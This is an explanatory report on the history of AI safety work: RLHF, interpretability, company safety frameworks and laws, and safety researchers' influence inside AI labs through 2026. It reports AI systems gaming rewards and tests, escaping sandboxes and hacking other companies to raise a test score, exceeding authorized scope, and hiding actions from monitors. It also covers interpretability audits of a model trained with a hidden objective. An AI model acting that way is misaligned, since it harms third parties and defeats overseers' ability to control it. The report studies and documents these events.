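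Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disputed Christiano's view. He argued that no other company focused on making AI more capable had set up RLHF before ChatGPT, except Anthropic, whose staff largely came from the same group. He didn't accept Schulman as an independent replacement either, because Schulman was also motivated by safety. DeepMind's Sparrow is a weak exception to Habryka's claim, since Irving worked on it.

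Böhm's paper suggests that, once the 2017 result was public, a research version for language models would have appeared at almost the same time without OpenAI's team. The table suggests that an unconnected company would have taken longer to build a product around it. A delay of a year or two seems plausible, but the histories include no company that had the language models, lacked access to the RLHF papers and looked for a solution.

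### Safer models or more marketable ones

The same debate was about whether RLHF had done good. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF. He thought the release had brought powerful AI 8 to 16 weeks closer. Christiano estimated one to four weeks, and thought a chatbot trained only on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how good the underlying models had become.

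Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, became notorious for hostile replies soon after it appeared in early 2023. Habryka cited another writer's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and concluded that RLHF made the difference between a product a company could sell and one it couldn't. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. The case can't settle much, because it involves only one chatbot and a guess about its training.

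The argument that RLHF benefits safety starts with its visible effects on models. Lambert credits it with making them both helpful and harmless, and with carrying good behavior over to new subjects better than training on examples does. Christiano's argument was more about research. He thought people would learn more about the harder problems by first building the basic solution and seeing where it failed.

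Some of those failures appeared early. In one variant of the 2017 experiment, the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, and a system playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Ziegler and colleagues warned that training rewards a model for exploiting quirks of the labeling process. The critics' most serious objection is that a model that learns to please its raters may look safer than it is. Other charges were weaker. One critic commenting on Christiano's post suggested that RLHF had made models more inclined to resist being shut down, but another commenter pointed out that the study in question had found much the same tendency in large models trained without RLHF.

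Christiano's defense against the charge of speeding up AI also limits the credit he can claim. If others would soon have developed RLHF anyway, developing it early did little harm, but the only benefit was that safety researchers could start on the next problem sooner. If the original group was hard to replace, as Habryka argues, it bears more responsibility for the commercial boom but also deserves more credit for whatever RLHF did to improve models' behavior.

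### Interpretability and the people who carried it

A neural network is a long list of numbers, and looking at them doesn't reveal how the network reaches an answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reconstruct the calculation by finding out what each internal part responds to and how the parts combine. Olah coined the term. In 2020 he and his colleagues at OpenAI began publishing the "Circuits" articles in *Distill*, an online journal he had helped found. In a network that recognizes images, they found, for example, parts that responded to car windows and wheels and fed into another part that detected whole cars.

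Olah then cofounded Anthropic, where his team extended the work to language models in 2021. At this stage the idea, the person and the institution are almost impossible to separate, because Olah had chosen the problem, developed the methods and helped found the company that then paid for a team to pursue them for years without an obvious product.

The method next spread largely through people. Neel Nanda, who had worked with Olah at Anthropic, went on to lead a team at Google DeepMind. Mentoring programs brought in many newcomers, and by 2024 entrepreneurs were founding interpretability companies such as Goodfire. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that the demand for advisors pushed some academic language researchers into the subject. Two of them, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, wrote in a 2024 paper that the subject appealed partly because students need advisors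 and funders need grant recipients.

Critics see this as evidence that institutions created the demand. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. Researchers in language processing complained that the trainees often rediscovered existing methods. If they are right, the basic idea depended less on Olah's circle than the circle's reputation suggests, and the circle contributed more by attracting people and money to the idea. Companies also have a commercial reason to understand their products, so some of this work would probably have happened without the safety field.

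Interpretability's practical results are harder to judge than its growth. In 2025 Anthropic ran an exercise in which four teams examined a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden objective. Three teams had access to the model's internal workings and training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth could only send the model questions, and failed. Some of the successful teams used interpretability tools, but one wasn't allowed the main tool and found the answer by searching the training data. Access to the model and its data clearly helped in this exercise, but how much interpretability contributed was uncertain. Real faults may also be harder to find than one that researchers planted.

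Developers have disagreed about how far to pursue the method. According to Transformer, Google DeepMind announced in late 2025 that it was pulling back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work. Nanda has described meaningful advances but doubts that the method alone will make AI safe.

### Comparing the two

Interpretability reached researchers outside its original circle sooner than RLHF did. Academics were taking it up within about four years of the "Circuits" articles, while RLHF took six years to reach a major model built without the people who first developed it. But RLHF is the stronger example of an idea that works without its originators, because Meta's engineers used it to train a model for release, while interpretability spread mainly as a research subject, with students and grants.

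Incentives probably explain much of the difference. RLHF gives a company a chatbot that people prefer to use, while interpretability gives it information about its model, which is valuable only if the information is reliable and someone acts on it. Commercial demand could therefore take over from the safety field in spreading RLHF, but it has done much less to spread interpretability.

Talented people in the right company didn't guarantee success either. Christiano and Irving also hoped to develop debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge difficult questions. Christiano expected debate to start giving interesting results with one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but later judged that his estimate of the model size needed was off by a factor of about 100. The people and the employer were largely the same as for RLHF, so the difference in the two methods'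 early influence came mostly from the methods themselves and how well they suited the models of the time.

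## Case histories of rules: how company safety frameworks became commitments and laws

Safety frameworks lack the commercial appeal that helped RLHF spread, because their purpose is to make a company spend money on safeguards or hold a model back. The original idea also called for a company to state in advance what it would do if the safeguards weren't ready. One company had adopted the idea by September 2023. The California law based on it contains no general duty to stop.

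### How a framework works

A framework has four parts. The rule for biological weapons in the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) is an example of how they fit together. The rule concerned catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| Part | Anthropic's rule in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Access to the model would substantially raise the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks |
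| Test | Regular evaluations, developed with biosecurity experts, to catch warning signs before a model reaches the threshold |
| Required safeguards | Security that criminals and other non-state attackers are unlikely to defeat; before release, controls on misuse and intensive attempts by experts to get around them |
| If the safeguards are missing | Pause training or delay release |

The security requirement applied even to a model that Anthropic never released. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, can run it without the company's restrictions.

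Anthropic called this set of safeguards AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), after the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. It put them into effect in May 2025. By the company's own account (Anthropic, 2026), the policy pushed it to develop more accurate classifiers, which are programs that screen questions and answers and block dangerous content. That is a real change in conduct, but only Anthropic can say how much of it would have happened without the policy.

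The test worked less well than the safeguards. Anthropic's models eventually passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they end. The company therefore applied the safeguards as a precaution, without knowing whether its models had crossed the threshold.

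In May 2025, the month Anthropic first had to meet its ASL-3 security requirement, it also excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that security had to withstand, according to the version history in Anthropic (2026). Earlier, after reviewing its first year under the policy, the company had reported finishing one round of evaluations three days late and then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. It disclosed both changes and gave reasons for the longer interval, but a company that writes its own rules can always loosen them when they become inconvenient.

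### The authors

The framework idea came from largely the same group of people as RLHF. Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center after leaving OpenAI, and its evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became the independent group METR. Anthropic wrote that its 2023 policy was in the spirit of a framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice.

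ARC Evals published its own outline a week later. In METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the group credited Christiano with much of the content, and thanked Chris Painter and Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of Open Philanthropy, for help with framing and language. A good policy, in its view, had to cover five things:

- limits, the observations that would show it was unsafe to continue;
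- protections, the safeguards needed up to that point;
- evaluation, the procedure for catching early warnings;
- response, including a readiness to pause;
- accountability, so that outsiders could check compliance and the company couldn't quietly change the rules.

The outline was meant to appeal both to people who wanted to halt AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry. Both groups could agree to stop if tests found a specified danger, because they disagreed mainly about whether the tests would find it. *RSPs are pauses done right*, a post from October 2023, presented the policies to supporters of a pause as a concrete proposal that their campaign lacked. Other readers feared that companies would offer voluntary policies instead of regulation. ARC Evals edited its page that month to say that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

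It is hard to say how replaceable the authors were. Biosafety levels already offered a model for matching safeguards to danger, and Anthropic also cited government proposals in Britain, the EU and the United States as an influence. The ARC Evals page links to a California state senator and a British minister who were already discussing responsible scaling, though they could have picked up the phrase from ARC Evals, which had been consulting with several parties. Some system of safety levels would probably have appeared within a year or so without these authors. The explicit promise to pause depended more on them, since a government looking for voluntary cooperation had less reason to ask for it.

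### From one company to sixteen

Anthropic claims that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own. OpenAI published one in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's. Both companies copied the structure of Anthropic's framework but used their own vocabulary. OpenAI graded risks from low to critical, while DeepMind defined "critical capability levels".

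Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, attributes such copying by competitors to recruitment. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, an institution's hiring power spread the idea. However, he doesn't name the companies or the practices, and he has an interest in believing that Anthropic improves its competitors.

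Governments were applying pressure at the same time. Britain was preparing its first AI safety summit in the autumn of 2023 and was already advocating "responsible capability scaling", as Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* noted with approval. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish their own frameworks. DeepMind had published its framework days earlier, which suggests that the summit at least affected the timing.

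Institutions mattered most at this step. The Seoul signatories included Samsung, the Korean internet company Naver and the Chinese developer Zhipu. None of them had been founded by AI safety researchers or had much reason to compete with Anthropic for recruits. It is hard to see who other than the two host governments, Britain and South Korea, would have obtained their signatures. METR made compliance easier by offering advice and writing sample frameworks, including one for developers behind the frontier. Its index, *Published company policies*, lets outsiders compare what the companies promised.

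### Which wording reached the law

Governments kept the idea of a threshold almost unchanged when they took up the framework, and in each text below the company sets its own thresholds. Governments kept less of the duty to stop.

| Text | Date | What the company must do if safeguards fall short |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals' outline | September 2023 | Pause, with an exception if competitors are pressing ahead dangerously |
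| Anthropic's first policy | September 2023 | Pause training or delay release |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | In the extreme case, neither develop nor deploy the model |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | July 2025 | Proceed only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | In force January 2026 | No general duty to stop, but it must follow the framework it has published |

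The EU code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act. It therefore comes closest to giving the original idea legal weight.

SB 53 requires large developers to describe their thresholds for catastrophic risk, the mitigations they apply, their use of outside assessors, their security for unreleased weights and their internal governance. Those items correspond closely to the limits, protections, evaluation and accountability in the ARC Evals outline. The outline's other item, response, is missing, because a developer must review its safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model, but the law doesn't require any particular decision. However, the law covers much smaller disasters than Anthropic's first policy did, starting at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

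Legislators in California and New York had tried to go further. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with a similar ban in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The Illinois law, SB 315, is also similar to California's.

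*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organization GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for the California, New York and EU rules. Anthropic claims only that the principles behind the frameworks helped inform the rules. The close match between the frameworks and SB 53 supports at least Anthropic's claim. Legislators could ask for a document that the main companies already had, which must have made it harder for those companies to call the requirement unworkable. ARC Evals had predicted in 2023 that voluntary policies would give the world practice for regulation.

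Legislatures made the companies' promises enforceable, and two governors largely determined how far the laws went. But without the frameworks, legislators would have had to devise this kind of rule themselves or choose a different one.

As a side effect, enforcement also gives a company that can be punished for breaking its published framework a reason to publish a cautious legal document and state its more ambitious goals elsewhere. Anthropic now meets the legal requirements through a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework". The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms appear in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objected that this document is weaker than the company's own policy and has no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally.

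### Anthropic drops the pledge

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

Anthropic gave three main reasons. Its tests couldn't establish clearly enough that a model had crossed a threshold, so they did little to persuade anyone else to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And some of the safeguards needed at later levels were probably beyond any single company. For example, according to a RAND report Anthropic cited, security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will likely require help from the national security community.

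The argument behind these was that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry measures alone. It promises to delay development if it is about to have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Neither condition covers a close race against at least one careless competitor, when a pause would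 hurt Anthropic most and is perhaps most needed. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, answered that people had relied on the old promises, and that breaking them would make it harder for companies and governments to trust each other's commitments. He credited Anthropic with announcing the change before breaking the pledge in practice. In his follow-up on the details, he called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments." He also cited Peter Wildeford's view that voluntary self-governance will have largely failed if Anthropic, at least while it is ahead, doesn't follow the rules it recommends for everyone.

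The ARC Evals outline had an exception for dangerous competitors from the start, as Anthropic's defenders can point out, but its conditions were strict. A company had to exhaust its other options, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Version 3 keeps part of this, because Anthropic must acknowledge high risks in its reports and get board approval when it relies heavily on comparisons with competitors. But it makes the exception the normal arrangement rather than a last resort.

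In a footnote to its 2023 policy, Anthropic had also rejected a related argument, that dangerous models from other companies would make it acceptable for its own models to be dangerous. It warned that this reasoning could start a race to the bottom.

People played a large part in the change. Karnofsky, who had helped ARC Evals present the idea in 2023, later joined Anthropic and argued for replacing firm commitments with ambitious goals. The institution's procedures allowed this, since the chief executive and a designated officer can propose changes to the policy and the board can approve them. The pledge lasted two and a half years and, as far as the public record shows, never forced Anthropic to give up a major model.

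The non-binding goals have produced some work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards, almost three months before the target date. Its goal was to match or beat the combined findings of the outsiders it pays to look for such weaknesses. Such goals are most useful for work a company is willing to do anyway, and they can't replace a rule about when to stop.

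### What OpenAI's "Critical" label did

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach "Critical", the highest level for cyberattack capability in its safety framework. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September it rated Astra Critical, the first time it had given any model that rating, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers.

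The label led OpenAI to restrict access. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The first edition of OpenAI's framework, in 2023, barred the company from further developing a model that remained at the critical level after safeguards. Since a 2025 revision, the label has called for safeguards during development as well as before release.

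The framework seems to have given OpenAI a set procedure when it needed one. It is unclear how much difference the framework made, because OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems in July, and almost any management would have tightened control of a stronger model after that.

### A threshold with no pause attached

Anthropic's policy now has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company considers it met if AI could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI plausibly accounts for much of a doubling in the rate of progress. A doubling means two years' progress in one. If computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a single year.

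METR, an outside reviewer of Anthropic's evidence, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, just short of the required 2. With the ninefold baseline above, that would be a gain of about 76-fold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

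On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and the underlying forecasts are largely confidential. Meeting the threshold commits the company to outside review of its risk reports if they are significantly redacted. Anthropic also plans to keep comprehensive records of its AI development and do more ambitious security research. It doesn't have to pause unless one of the two competitive situations applies.

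METR's role had changed since 2023. It had helped develop the idea, and now it was checking how Anthropic applied it, with access to confidential data that almost no other outsider had. But METR had this access by agreement with Anthropic, which could redact non-public information from the published review. A regulator with a legal right to the data could do the same work without the company's agreement.

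Amodei now wants the law to require some of what his company's policy no longer promises. In his November essay, he argued that a general halt to AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but proposed legislation with mandatory testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement. A draft federal bill from Anthropic that leaked in the autumn would have overridden much of existing state law. Thezvi judged that this made the bill not clearly better than passing nothing.

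## What safety researchers changed inside AI companies

Safety frameworks leave most decisions about training and release to the companies that write them, so the people who work there may matter a great deal. Several of those decisions since 2021 have known dates and stated reasons, so we can ask whether safety researchers changed them or managers would have made the same choices anyway.

### How employees can change a decision

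Safety researchers influence AI companies most directly by doing the safety work themselves. In August 2026 OpenAI described a monitoring system that reads a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors, so someone had to persuade management to pay for it as well as do the work of building it.

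Employees also advise on releases. At OpenAI, this work is overseen by the Safety Advisory Group, a committee whose leadership rotates every year. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that the team responsible for catastrophic risks lost two heads in under a year, but OpenAI still published a revised safety framework in 2025. The procedure evidently survived the staff changes, though outsiders can't tell whether the advice was as good afterwards.

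Researchers can also hold colleagues to a norm. Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety at OpenAI, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access after the company had publicly promised far more. He says that when he asked his colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", nobody had a good answer.

Finally, employees can threaten to leave, or leave and start a competitor. Both depend on how hard they would be to replace.

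### Leaving OpenAI to found Anthropic

Dario and Daniela Amodei and the colleagues who started Anthropic with them in 2021 took the last of these routes. Amodei later explained that they thought the risks of AI depended heavily on the choices of the people building it, so a company that built it carefully and published its safety methods could make the whole industry safer than it would be without that company.

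This is one of the clearest cases in the field's history of influence through people. No law or accident required a new company, and employees with less standing probably could not have raised the money and taken so many colleagues with them. Their effect is harder to judge because it depends on what would have happened if they had stayed at OpenAI. They might have delayed releases there, or lost the arguments that later safety researchers lost.

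Anthropic's founders also gave OpenAI's remaining researchers somewhere to go. John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI who led its alignment work, moved to Anthropic in August 2024. A threat to resign carries more weight when a competitor is hiring. Amodei's claim that recruits put pressure on the companies they turn down relies on the same competition for staff. But thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it is known for, so other companies may overestimate how much recruits care about it.

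### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's board used its formal power to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* summarizes later reporting on the reasons. Altman had allegedly misled the board, in one case by giving a member the false impression that another member, Tasha McCauley, wanted a third, Helen Toner, removed. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, had reportedly compiled 20 examples of Altman misleading executives.

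Altman was back within a week. About 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. The board had the legal authority to keep him out, but it couldn't run the company without employees or money. Altman also regained his board seat in March 2024, after an investigation concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal."

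Several safety researchers apparently refused to sign the letter, including Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, although he too called on the board to resign. By the following May, eight people known for their concern about safety had left, including both team leaders, and OpenAI closed the team. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, gave up equity to be free to criticize the company.

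The crisis is evidence of who held power in the company. Nearly the whole staff could make a threat that overrode the board, and a few safety researchers had no comparable threat to make. The crisis can't show whether a board could stop a dangerous release, because the reported complaint was about Altman's honesty and not about a particular model.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

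A week later, employees of AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller companies (*AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They had good reason to address the government, because fear of losing ground to competitors had already helped persuade Anthropic to drop its pledge to pause.

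Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI, later put the number of signatories at 1,386. In a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, she guessed that this was 8–10% of all employees at the leading companies. That is a lot of people to take a public position, but far from the near-unanimity that brought Altman back.

The request was also mild enough for executives to support. Amodei signed the letter, and OpenAI endorsed the request in a statement saying that AI development might someday accelerate so much that "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement" (reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). The letter did not commit either company to slowing down. Its most visible effect was on the language of the debate, since Amodei used its title in his own proposal six weeks later.

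### Why the companies paused training

By 30 July Altman had said that the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause training. On 18 August the company announced that it had suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

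PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes OpenAI's explanation for the pause. The company said that as models improve, "the risks associated with developing and testing them internally also grow", and that it "wanted to take the time necessary to meet those standards." The pause also followed the first signs that Astra might reach the Critical level.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Claude models reached the internet from test environments that Anthropic thought it had sealed, and got into other organizations' systems. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

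OpenAI stopped again in September, this time pausing training of its most capable models for 11 days, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that OpenAI used the time to have teams of agents attack its defenses. The agents found unknown software flaws, escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

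Outside researchers at METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, then said on 22 October that a review earlier in the year had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

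The breaches came before the pauses at both companies, and a manager with no interest in AI safety would probably also have stopped training systems that were attacking other businesses. The PYMNTS headline contrasted OpenAI with Meta, which was speeding up. Employees of both OpenAI and Meta had signed the July letter, so the signatures can't explain the difference, but only OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

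Safety researchers probably had more influence on how OpenAI used the time. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into its new secure environments before other work, while many other tasks remained paused. If OpenAI had been worried only about another embarrassing hack, it would have had less reason to choose that order.

The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra looks more like the work of safety staff. OpenAI had planned to release the model publicly in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), the reported reason was that the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Somebody had to run those tests and take the results seriously. But OpenAI could have made the same decision on commercial grounds alone, because business customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions either,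 and the news came during the September pause, when another incident would have been very damaging.

### Amodei's essay and the promise to admit evaluators

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. First, he wrote, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that a similar group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, and he urged every leading company to act as if the attack had happened to it.

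Amodei thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. He sees current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight." On this argument, a slowdown is valuable only if enough capable researchers are available to use the time, so slowing down and training safety researchers complement each other.

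He didn't give pressure from his employees as a reason. But a researcher had resigned from Anthropic earlier that month with dire warnings about AI, partly because of the Hugging Face attack. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (KJZZ, 2026) reports that the resignation caught lawmakers' attention. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to appear responsible but also a reason to avoid promising delays. Altman agreed with the essay the same day and said the issue had already been "a primary topic of discussions we've had at OpenAI in recent weeks" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

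Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access; companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress; and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic could take only the first step on its own, and it promised to do so. The evaluators would report incidents, examine how the company trained its models and check whether it followed its own safety rules. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

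Both promises came on 12 September, more than two weeks before the companies signed a White House accord that called for independent assessment. California sued OpenAI in mid-November over what its attorney general described as 80 incidents of lost control, but OpenAI had said on 9 October that it was already finalizing contracts with assessors. The accord and the lawsuit therefore can't explain the original promises, though they may have made them harder to abandon. The summer's hacks are the stronger rival explanation, and Amodei named the largest as a reason.

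### Where the promises stood in December

Anthropic had come closer to keeping its promise than OpenAI. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. It wrote, "We want to be publicly accountable for the decisions we're making," but said it couldn't publish everything because some information could help malicious actors or competitors.

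That limit mattered almost immediately, when Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report still gives METR's main conclusions about risk, and METR could at least state where evidence was missing and which conclusions depended on it.

Anthropic also chose the consulting company Accenture as an evaluator, which raised a different problem. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, some evaluators objected to organizations assessing companies with which they have other significant business.

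OpenAI announced four pilot projects on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company said public reports could "give people a clearer view of how labs are evaluating and managing" risks. It also linked the projects to the White House accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi pointed out that the announcement didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise.

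| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what employees say |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR proposed; a second project awaits agreement |
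| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests of model behavior after training | Six weeks; can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |

None of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which was a central purpose of Amodei's proposal. The evaluators also can't read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators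 over time.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce staff working on site at OpenAI, which is more access than most outside testers have had. The two organizations plan a longer follow-up in early 2027, with access to more models.

### Three dismissals

Before OpenAI announced the pilots, it fired three employees who had worked closely with outsiders on safety. Tomek Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems' reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. Wang had publicly promoted the July letter. One of their supporters said the three were central to all of these efforts.

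Korbak said OpenAI gave him no reason for firing him except the way he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* prints OpenAI's full statement, which said the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and denied that the company had punished anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI wasn't more specific, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), and outsiders can't tell which account is right.

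Outside evaluators got less access than Altman had promised, but that doesn't show that the three were as hard to replace as their supporters believe. Balesni saw the evaluators negotiating over access in the week he was fired, so the shortfall began before the dismissals, and his presence hadn't prevented it.

Whatever the reason for the firings, they show how easily safety researchers inside a company can lose their influence. A researcher who loses the job also loses access to the models, the records and most of the people making decisions. Wang warned that the remaining employees would conclude that they too could be fired if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups.

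### Whether safety researchers help risky companies

Some critics think that safety researchers make these companies more dangerous by working for them, partly because they lend the companies a good reputation. Transformer's essay on the field's insularity describes "safety-washing", in which executives warn that AI could be catastrophic and then offer their own safety research as a reason to let them build it first. Researchers who disagree may find it hard to say so in print. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, legal and communications staff who checked papers for unflattering implications, and said that researchers avoided projects they didn't think they could publish.

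Another concern, which Amodei admits, is that "being ahead also accelerates the field." He believes a company can improve its competitors' practices most when it leads, but can still do so to some extent from behind. Thezvi replies that Anthropic therefore didn't need to compete for the lead. In his view, Anthropic encourages other companies to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices, which does more harm than good if even the best practices are inadequate.

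Amodei answers that several companies and countries could build powerful AI without Anthropic, so the important question is how carefully they do it. He argues that if responsible developers stopped, authoritarian states might build it first. He also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

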